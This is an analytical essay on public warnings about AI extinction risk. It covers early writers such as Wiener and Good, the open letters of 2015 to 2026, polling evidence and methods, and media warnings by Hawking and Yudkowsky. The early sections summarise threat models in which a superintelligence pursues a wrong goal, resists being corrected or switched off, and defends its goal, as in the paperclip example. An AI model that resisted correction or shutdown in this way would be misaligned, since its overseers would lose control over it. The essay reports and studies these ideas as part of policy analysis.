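# Public warnings about AI risk: open letters, media statements and one-person campaigns, and what has worked

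## What public warnings about AI try to change, and how that is measured

Public warnings about AI risk are attempts to persuade people outside the field that advanced artificial intelligence could do severe harm, up to human extinction. Since 2014, scientists, company executives and private individuals have steadily issued such warnings by signing open letters, writing books, giving interviews, resigning from their jobs, making online videos, meeting lawmakers and protesting alone. A warning's channel is the route by which it reaches people, such as a letter, video or meeting. Its messenger is the person or organization that the audience sees giving it.

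Most people who give these warnings rely on roughly the same argument. Developers are building machines that do more and more of the thinking that people do. If that continues, somebody may build a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would pursue the goal its makers gave it, which might be the wrong one because they were careless or because what they wanted was hard to specify. It would also plan better than they do, so by the time they saw the mistake they might be unable to correct the system or switch it off. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) uses the term existential risk for dangers that threaten either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

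*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites surveys in which both experts and the general public judge the catastrophic risks of AI unlikely. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who wrote the paper, want stricter rules on AI, so they have no motive to play down the danger. People can still warn about a disaster they think unlikely, just as most people who insure a house do not expect it to burn.

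### Warnings before 2014

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had published much of the argument by 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) described checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. The designers of such a machine lose track of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. This is harmless in checkers, but Wiener also imagined a factory that makes as many bottles as it can and bankrupts its owner, who learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. In another of his examples, a machine trains on war games and then wins a real war on points, but the nation does not survive. Since a machine may act too fast for anyone to step in, he concluded, people had better be sure that "the purpose put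 into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener thought the public was wrong to believe that nothing could come out of a machine that people had not put into it, and to conclude that machines would always stay under human control. But he made this complaint to scientists, in a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959 and then in the journal *Science*. A decade earlier he had tried to reach a larger audience with an article that the New York Times invited. He rewrote it at an editor's request, but the paper never ran it. The essay, *The Machine Age* (1949), lay in the MIT archives until an independent scholar found it in December 2012.

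The British statistician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition is his warning, but he opened the paper by writing that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good too was addressing specialists. The paper grew out of talks at a neuropsychiatric institute in 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in 1963, according to *Good 1964*, a flyingpenguin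 blog post that reprints his acknowledgements.

Of the early warnings, Bill Joy's probably came closest to reaching a mass audience. Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine *Wired* (Joy, 2000). He discussed robotics together with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) because the products of all three might copy themselves. He wrote that one robot can become many, unlike a bomb, which blows up only once. He thought an intelligent robot was possible by 2030, and he called for "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, reported a few months later that the article was "getting a lot of buzz" and that CNN had interviewed Joy about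 it.

After that, a small circle around Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky continued the discussion. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), took up Good's idea directly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It resists any attempt to change that goal and turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

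Little of this got beyond specialists, partly because there was so little of it, and partly because most of these authors gave ordinary readers nothing to do. In 2009 Bostrom could count three serious books and one major paper on existential risk in recent years. His paperclip paper ends by advising people to build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, arguing that somebody will probably build it eventually and that it could protect people from other dangers, such as nanotechnological weapons. That is advice for designers and their funders. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for an academic volume, began with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. This may well be true, but it doesn't suggest anything the public could do, such as sign a petition.

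Neither reason applies to Joy, who had both an audience and a demand. He said that people who knew about the dangers told him his worries were nothing new and that experts had already written about them. He asked in reply whether all that writing "has reached people". Yet he next took the issues to experts himself, raising them at two Aspen Institute events and proposing that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take them up.

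AI experts, meanwhile, mostly disagreed with the warnings. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested outreach to tell people how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, later recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. A journalist who asked a leading AI researcher about the warnings in 2009 would therefore probably have been told that they weren't worth reporting. By Selman's account, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about five years later, mainly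 because machine perception had begun to work. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking took the warning to the general press, and the first of the big open letters followed in 2015.

### From reach to policy

A warning can fail at any of several steps before it changes policy. The first is reach, which is how many people saw or heard the message, and for how long. Attention is whether they read past the headline or looked for more afterwards. Attitudes are what people believe or favour when asked, for example whether AI could cause extinction or whether governments should restrict it. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others. Next is action, such as signing a petition or ringing a representative's office. The last step is policy, meaning the rules that governments and companies adopt.

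Attitude towards an issue differs from salience, which is how much weight people give it. Someone may tell a pollster that she is very concerned about AI but leave it out when asked about the country's biggest problems, and she is unlikely to change her vote over it. Trippenbach and colleagues point to research finding that when the public gives an issue little weight, elites and institutions largely settle the outcome, whatever people say they favour. A single meeting may persuade a lawmaker whose voters have never thought about the subject, and in that case reach and salience hardly matter. A warning to the general public depends on both.

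The best-known warning of 2023 was the statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It drew attention but did not make AI risk a salient issue for the public. Trippenbach and colleagues judge it the most successful effort so far at capturing public and media attention, and in various polls around 60% of people report concern about losing control of AI. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Google searches for "AI extinction" also stayed extremely low.

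The 60% held steady over the period, so it is not evidence that the statement raised concern; many of those people may have worried already. Search counts are a rough measure, since a reader convinced by a headline has no need to look anything up. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, so the stalled statement is a convenient example for them. The low ranking is harder to dismiss, because surveys from before the current wave of AI found much the same.

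Warnings on other subjects have had more effect. The same authors credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary about the climate, with raising the salience of their issues and mobilising people. They doubt that warnings about extinction by AI can work as the nuclear ones did, because viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many millions had lived through the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

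### What each kind of evidence can show

Campaigners and researchers offer several kinds of evidence that a warning worked. From weakest to strongest, they are view counts, questions asked before and after the warning without a control group, polls, survey experiments, and records of what officials did.

View counts are a poor measure of reach, because a million views may come from far fewer than a million people, many of whom may have left after five seconds. They also don't show whether anyone's beliefs changed. A speaker can measure beliefs by asking the audience what they think before and after a talk. But people who come to a talk on AI risk are unlike people who stay at home, and without a control group (a similar set of people who did not hear the talk), nobody can tell whether the answers would have changed anyway.

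A poll with a good sample can represent a whole country, and repeating the same questions over the years shows how public attitudes and the salience of the issue change. But if concern rises in a year with an open letter, two bestsellers and a chatbot scandal, the poll alone cannot show which of them caused the rise.

A survey experiment can measure whether a warning changes people's opinions. It assigns respondents at random to different messages and compares their answers. In an invented example, a researcher recruits 2,000 people and tosses a coin to decide whether each watches a ten-minute warning about AI or a ten-minute video about gardening. She asks everyone three times whether the government should slow AI down. Between the first and second rounds of questions, newspapers report a serious accident with a chatbot.

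| Share who say yes | Before | Right after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched the AI warning | 40% | 52% | 48% |
| Watched the gardening film | 40% | 45% | 45% |

The proper estimate of the film's effect is 7 points, the difference between the two groups right afterwards. The coin toss makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, prior interest and everything else except the film. The 12-point gain in the top row overstates the effect because the gardeners also gained 5 points, either because of the news or because the first round of questions had set them thinking.

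Even 7 points may overstate the film's effect. People who have just watched ten minutes of warnings can guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and some may give it. Random assignment does not remove this problem, called a demand effect, because only the group that saw the film got the hint. If the demand effect accounts for 2 of the 7 points, the film changed the minds of only 5 people in a hundred. The researcher cannot tell the size of the demand effect from the results alone, but she can disguise the purpose of the study, put the key question in a survey that seems unrelated, or tell some respondents what she hopes to find and measure how far their answers shift.

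After a month the gap between the groups is down to 3 points, perhaps because people forgot the film, heard the other side or lost the wish to please. With about 1,000 people in each group, chance can easily move the gap by 4 points in either direction. So the researcher can be fairly sure that the film shifted answers on the day, but she cannot say whether any effect was left a month later. To reduce the margin of error to 3 points, she would need more than 2,100 people per group at the follow-up, when some of her original respondents will have stopped replying. An advocate could report the film's effect as 12, 7 or 3 points and cite real data for each figure.

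Survey experiments also cannot show whether a message would hold people's attention outside the study, because respondents are required to watch to the end. At home, they might have scrolled past. Most of these studies record what people say they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. Some tests do not measure change at all, such as MaxDiff, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling messages from a small set.

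Bills, votes, hearing transcripts and signed agreements are the only direct evidence about the last step, but they should rank highest only if something in the record ties the act to the warning. A legislator may say in a hearing that a constituent's visit prompted her bill, or the bill may copy the wording of an open letter. Without such a link, a law passed six months after a letter has the same weakness as the evidence in the top row of the table, because many other things happened between the warning and the change.

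## Open letters by scientists and public figures

An open letter is a public text with a list of signatories. Newspapers are far more likely to report a warning about AI if Stephen Hawking or the head of OpenAI has signed it. The list also shows readers how many people support the warning and how eminent they are.

Two American non-profits organised most of the well-known letters about AI. The Future of Life Institute, whose president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, published a letter on AI research in January 2015 and helped to organise one on autonomous weapons that July. In March 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause, and in October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in March 2026, endorsed by the Future of Life Institute, unions,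 churches and campaign groups.

### How organisers put a letter together

Organisers first decide what to ask for. In the 2015 research letter, they asked for more work on making AI systems reliable and beneficial, which any university or funder could start on its own. In the pause letter, they asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the request applied only to the very few companies able to train such systems. The Center for AI Safety asked for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, but didn't specify who should do what.

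Organizers then cut the text, because every additional claim gives somebody a reason not to sign. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that its statement was only 22 words long because he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. He thought "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. The preamble was more than twice as long as the statement, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In it, the Center said the statement was also meant to help people voice their worries about the most severe risks, which they found hard to do. A researcher who had kept quiet could now see that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, had the same worry.

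The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is about 450 words long and avoids the words "risk", "danger" and "extinction". The nearest it comes to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". People could therefore sign it because they wanted AI systems to do what their users intend, even if they didn't believe that AI might kill everyone. The signatories included Yudkowsky and Bostrom, Horvitz and Selman, whose panel had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion six years earlier, and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory. LeCun was not among the signatories of the extinction statement when it came out in 2023.

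Letters drafted this way are too vague to guide policy. A minister who read the extinction statement on 30 May 2023 and believed every word would still not have known which law to propose. But the statement showed that several hundred named experts were willing to put extinction by AI in the same sentence as nuclear war. Before that day, a journalist could have dismissed the idea as the concern of a few eccentrics. AI company employees used similar techniques in July 2026. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked for groundwork for a later intervention so that people who didn't want an intervention yet could sign.

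Once the text is fixed, organisers look for their first signatories in private. The Center for AI Safety began with a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month. The statement then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed. For the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry in the weeks before publication, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper by two MIT students. Institute staff had written the text after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several other non-profits. Everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. They could sign it as written or decline, so signing did not necessarily mean agreeing with all of it.

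Organizers also have to check that signatures are real. The Center for AI Safety reported in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had confirmed each one by email or personal contact, which was manageable with a few hundred names. Somebody shared the pause letter on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters added people who had never signed. The Future of Life Institute admitted this within days and said that it had tightened its process and that all the names at the top of the list were genuine.

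Critics were therefore right about the list as it stood in the first days. Even the final total is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec give more than 50,000 signatures, while other counts range from about 30,000 to 35,000. This uncertainty does little harm to the letter's case, because anyone can sign in a few seconds and thousands of extra signatures add little information. A professor's forged signature does more harm, because expert names persuade people to take the letter seriously.

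Organisers time the release for a moment when the subject is already in the news or the people they want to reach are gathered in one place. Russell and the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh presented the weapons letter at a press conference at a large AI meeting in Buenos Aires (Tegmark, 2015, *Open letter on AI weapons*). Governments had discussed such weapons at the United Nations in April, and Walsh told the Communications of the ACM (2015) that he hoped the letter would "help move the UN talks along". The pause letter appeared about two weeks after the release of GPT-4. The extinction statement came out two weeks after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that his own technology could "go quite wrong".

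Press coverage of an open letter usually leads with the most famous signatory. A celebrity signature brings the letter more readers, but it also changes who they think is behind it. More than 1,100 people had signed the pause letter when Fortune (2023) covered it, and the story began with Elon Musk. The host of WNYC's *Tech Leaders Say It's Time to Hit 'Pause' on AI* complained that the headlines made it sound like a story about him. The first people the host mentioned the letter to had assumed that big technology companies wanted to stop everyone else from competing. They were wrong about who had organised it, but Musk gave their suspicion some support because he was quietly setting up his own AI company at the time.

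The length of an open letter affects how much of it news coverage includes. The Future of Life Institute's letter, reprinted in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, asked for six measures besides the pause, too many to fit in a headline. They included auditing and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. The extinction statement was short enough for Meyer (2023) to print in full in the second paragraph of his article, and he pointed out that it was not an excerpt.

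### Six letters compared

| Letter | Form and length | Demand | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | About 450 words | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Over 70 scientists at release, 11,251 people in all | Musk gave $10 million; 37 research teams won grants |
| Autonomous weapons, July 2015 | Several paragraphs | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers at release, 34,378 people in all | UN talks went on; supporters were still asking for treaty negotiations in September 2026 |
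| Pause, March 2023 | Several paragraphs | Six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 1,100 at first, later tens of thousands | No major company paused |
| Extinction, May 2023 | One sentence, 22 words | That the risk be a global priority | More than 350, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | A British summit on AI safety five months later |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | One sentence, 30 words | A prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Over 1,000 experts and public figures at first, later 134,015 people | No prohibition |
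| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Declaration | That humans stay in charge of AI | More than 40 organisations | Too recent to judge |

The number of signatures has little to do with a letter's result. Only the research letter had an immediate, concrete result, and it has fewer signatures than the weapons, pause or superintelligence letters. Its demand was inexpensive enough for one rich man to meet alone. A pause would have required several competing companies to stop at once, and a weapons ban requires the agreement of states that may want the weapons. How easily a demand can be met seems to me a better predictor of success than the breadth of the coalition, though six cases are too few to prove it.

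### Did the letters cause what followed?

The case that an open letter led to action is strongest for the 2015 research letter. It came out on about 11 January, the date on *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Four days later Musk announced that he would give $10 million for research of the kind the letter recommended. He said he was committing the money because leading AI researchers were saying that AI safety was important and "I agree with them" (quoted in Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

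The Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million in grants. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, had contributed $1,186,000 of that money. Three projects worked on AI systems that learn what people prefer by observing them. Others dealt with machines that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control over weapons.

Musk gave the researchers' agreement as his reason for donating, which no donor did for any of the other letters. But he was already involved. He had signed the letter, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that he and dozens of other signatories had attended the conference in Puerto Rico, from 2 to 4 January, that produced it. He was also an adviser to the Cambridge centre and had voiced concern about AI before. The Future of Life Institute, which administered the money, had good reason to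 credit its own letter. Musk probably already believed that AI was dangerous, and the conference and the letter together probably showed him that respectable researchers would take money to work on the problem. Without the letter, he might have given the same amount a few months later, or given it to people outside the field.

The signatories of the weapons letter compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons. The letter cannot have started the UN talks, since governments had met on the subject three months before it appeared. The talks were also slow. In September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to begin negotiating a binding agreement at a conference that November. The letter may have helped keep the subject on the agenda for eleven years, but the dates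 alone aren't enough to establish this, because campaigners and several governments were pressing for the same thing throughout.

The pause letter failed a more direct test: none of the major AI companies stopped training, according to Castanet's 2025 article *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. The Future of Life Institute had believed that the companies would like a pause but feared losing ground to each other, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. If that is correct, a letter does little to solve the problem, because it shows each company that many people want them all to stop but doesn't assure any of them that the others will. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at Michigan who signed the letter, gave Struckman and Kupiec this reason for thinking a pause unlikely.

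The letter may also have had smaller effects. In the same week, a non-profit called the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to block new versions of GPT, but the letter probably did not prompt this, because such a complaint takes time to prepare. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, urged governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, claims that UNESCO used it to press its case, although UNESCO already had the framework. Peter Reiner, a signatory from the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies an excuse to be cautious and that they had in fact slowed down, but he added that it was impossible to know.

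In July 2023 the British Computer Society organised an open letter in response, signed by other experts who rejected what Fortune (2023) called the doomsday predictions of Musk and Altman. The society had already said that a pause was unrealistic and would help bad actors. Readers without technical training now had no good way to decide which group of experts to believe.

It is harder to tell whether the extinction statement led to the British summit. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced it on 7 June, eight days after the statement, and he had responded to the statement publicly by saying that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. But on 24 May, six days before the statement, Sunak had already met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and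 discussed existential threats with them. Roose reported that the same three men had also met President Biden and Vice President Harris that month. The statement may have made it easier for Sunak to defend a summit on a subject that had sounded like science fiction a year earlier, but we can't tell from the sequence of events whether he would have held one anyway.

### Free publicity for AI companies

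The signatures of those three executives gave critics their best argument. A writer in The Conversation saw "commercial incentives to manufacture fear" behind the extinction statement. The linguist Emily Bender, in a tweet that CJR quoted, accused the "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. An editorial in Nature argued that the companies might gain because governments that believe in an all-powerful machine compete to have it first, which brings investment and weakens the argument for regulation. It added that such warnings also let a small and uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

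This criticism has some merit when applied to the executives. Few people at the leading AI companies signed the pause letter, which would have delayed their employers' work by six months, but the heads of three of those companies signed a one-sentence statement that required nothing of them. This is consistent with wanting credit for concern without giving anything up, but also with being worried and thinking a pause would merely hand the lead to a rival. Altman did call for government licences for the most powerful models, which would have bound OpenAI too, though a sceptic could reply that licences keep out smaller competitors.

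The suspicion does not apply to most of the other signatories. Hinton had left his job at Google, he said, to speak more freely, and Russell is a professor whose field does not depend on chatbots. A company's motive for repeating a claim is also not evidence for or against the claim. The editorial describes a mechanism for the effect on investment but does not measure it, and investors had other reasons to buy into AI in the months after ChatGPT's release.

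The Future of Life Institute's reply to the charge of hype is weaker than it could be. Its staff argued that AI as capable as people at almost any task may well be possible, and sooner than many expected. That answers the charge that the letter exaggerates, but not the charge that it helps to sell the product, because an accurate description of a powerful machine is an even better advertisement than a false one. A better reply is that if a government acted on the pause letter or the superintelligence statement, the companies would lose far more than they had gained in publicity.

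Vice reported that some AI researchers and ethicists were more concerned that the extinction statement drew attention away from problems its own signatories had created and left unsolved. The Center for AI Safety's press release did mention such harms, and Hendrycks named misinformation and malicious use in it. The statement itself was 22 words long, which made it easy to print and sign, but it mentioned none of these harms.

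### A prohibition with a wide coalition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried to unite a large and varied coalition behind a 30-word statement. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and with strong public support. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, former Irish president Mary Robinson, conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* counted more than 1,000 experts and public figures. A Center for AI Safety newsletter soon reported over 50,000 signatories, and the Future of Life Institute has since recorded 134,015.

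Such a wide range of people could sign because the text leaves its conditions open. It doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, or whether a poll or a referendum would count as public support. Russell, who signed, wrote that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Castanet reported it under a headline about a ban. Someone who wants superintelligence delayed by five years for testing can sign, and so can someone who hopes the conditions will never be met, but they would disagree if a legislator asked them to help write the bill.

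Tegmark had also changed his mind about what to expect from such letters, and perhaps about whom they are for. He wrote to the heads of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign. He wanted to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the US government stepped in, and he was pleased that the dispute was no longer just "the nerds versus the nerds". By that standard, the statement's success depends on how it affected public opinion and politicians, which takes longer to measure than whether a company stopped a training run. A year later, no government had imposed a prohibition. The White House was trying to reduce limits on AI when the statement appeared, and the organisers had sought out people like Bannon to reach Trump's supporters.

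With *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), campaigners turned from celebrities to organisations. Its endorsers included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. An organisation can write to its members, employ lobbyists or raise the subject in wage negotiations, whereas most people who sign a web page do nothing further, and the organisers may be unable to reach them. However, hardly anyone opposes in principle the declaration's central demand that humans stay in charge of AI, and an AI company could agree with it without changing what it does.

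### What the signatories of the pause letter believed

In the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec asked signatories whether they agreed with the letter they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They got 37 responses to 143 emails and spoke to 21 people. The respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

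Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. They worried about misinformation, people's attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. In a summary of the paper quoted by MIT News, *Wired* wrote that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity".

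The respondents signed because they all thought AI companies were moving too fast and because they wanted to draw attention to it. Some hoped to give developers an excuse to slow down. Others were thinking of regulators; Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. A few feared catastrophe, including James Koppel, who argued that if powerful AI had even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind, nobody should build it.

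The study is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that the sample is biased. Three quarters of the people they wrote to did not contribute, and signatories with reservations may have been keener to respond than those who simply agreed. MIT is overrepresented. The paper was written for a course and has not been peer reviewed. It also gives no count of the signatories who feared extinction. Neither questionnaire asks about this directly, so "a large majority" is Struckman and Kupiec's interpretation of conversations and open answers. Still, they let the interviewees approve how the paper represented them, and the study's weaknesses do not easily account for a signatory who rejects nearly every line of the letter.

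These interviews suggest that organisers can make a specific demand and still attract a broad coalition. The pause letter did both because many signatories ignored its demand for a six-month pause and endorsed its general concern about AI. But when the companies kept training, the Future of Life Institute could not count on the experts who had signed to insist on six months, since so many of them had never believed in it. Legislators who asked these experts for advice would have heard many different policies.

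### What the public thought of the letters

Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, surveyed 2,407 US adults about the extinction statement on 2 and 3 June 2023, a few days after its release. Respondents read the statement and rated how far they agreed with it and how far they supported it. After adjusting the sample to resemble the adult population, the researchers estimated that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, while 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

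The 59% figure measures how people respond to the statement when a researcher shows it to them. It doesn't show that the statement had won over most Americans within a week. Respondents had just read it on the survey page, and many may never have seen it before. For all we know, they would have answered the same way a month earlier. The Center for AI Safety's own press release cites a poll, necessarily taken before the statement came out, in which 61% of Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity's future. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the wording differed, but they don't suggest a rise.

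Rethink Priorities did ask people both in April, before the statement, and in June, after it, how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI. The share who worried at most a little was 71% in April and 68% in June. If you picked one American at random from each month, the one from June would be more worried 52% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% if nothing had changed. This is not quite a fair test of the statement, which had been out for only three or four days. But any effect of the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and Altman's testimony had also occurred by June, and the two sets of answers were nearly the same.

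Respondents could also agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority without having to give anything up. Answers to other questions show that many people held the view lightly. When the researchers asked in April for the single most likely cause of human extinction, about 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which ranked below asteroids and pandemics. In June, the most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was around 1%. The median was 15%, and a minority who gave very high numbers raised the average to 26%. The June poll showed the statement to every respondent, so it had no comparison group for measuring whether the statement itself changed minds.

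The pause polled a little worse. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults about a pause on certain kinds of AI research and estimated that 51% would support it, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. The polling company YouGov had found 58% to 61% support with three versions of a similar question. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had, and added that others disagreed, to reduce demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the pollster wants.

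The researchers thought that this more neutral wording might explain the lower figure. I doubt it explains all of the difference, because 60% were still in favour when one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of the opposing view. The samples may have differed. The questions in both polls also told respondents about the signatories, so the results reflect opinions of them as well as of a pause.

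Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a new survey of 1,101 Americans, 342 of whom disagreed with the extinction statement and briefly explained why. The researchers sorted these comments by theme, and one comment could count under several.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
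| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many respondents who put other problems first objected to the statement's comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Others named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Respondents younger than the median age gave this kind of reason more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%). Among those who thought it was too early to worry, one said they had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. Another said they couldn't get Siri to take down a text message reliably.

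As the researchers admit, people don't always know why they hold an opinion, and some of these reasons may be afterthoughts. The sample was not weighted to match the population. But the comments suggest that not all of the 26% who rejected the statement opposed regulating AI. Several wrote that they didn't expect extinction but wanted AI monitored or used carefully. In the April poll, 70% of Americans thought a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, a larger share than agreed with the extinction statement in June.

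## Warnings by individual scientists and authors in the press, in books and on stage

Thousands of people are worried about AI, and editors ignore most of them. Editors are more likely to report one person's warning if the speaker has standing in the field, has recently changed their mind, has given something up to speak, and can state the claim in a sentence short enough for a headline. A change of mind surprises readers because they expect inventors to praise their inventions, and a sacrifice suggests that the speaker is sincere. It also helps if something has happened that week that the paper must cover anyway, because otherwise the editor has no reason to print the warning now instead of next month.

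### Stephen Hawking

Hawking was one of the most famous scientists alive, though he was a cosmologist and not an AI researcher. In May 2014 he, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote an opinion article in The Independent, and the headline named only Hawking. They tied it to *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. They added that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on.

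They complained that almost nobody studied these risks seriously outside four non-profit institutes, which they named. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of one of them, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014). The author notes under the article gave university posts and prizes but left out the board seats. The complaint may still have been right, but readers could not see that three of the authors were recommending an institute they advised.

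Hawking's best-remembered warning came in December 2014, when a BBC interviewer asked about his new communication system from Intel, which used a basic form of AI. He answered that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* balanced this with the view of Rollo Carpenter, who had made the chatbot Cleverbot and believed people would stay in charge for a decently long time. Readers had to choose between a physicist and a chatbot maker, neither of them a leading AI researcher. By the morning of 3 December, RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, was already repeating the quotation in *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014).

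The first big open letter came about six weeks after Hawking's remark. The remark probably didn't cause it, since the organisers must already have been planning the January conference that produced the letter.

### Yudkowsky in TIME

Yudkowsky was far less famous and had no change of mind to report, since he had been warning the industry for about 20 years. But his warning was tied to a news event and made a very quotable claim. On 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter appeared, TIME published his reply, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023). He had not signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if development continued.

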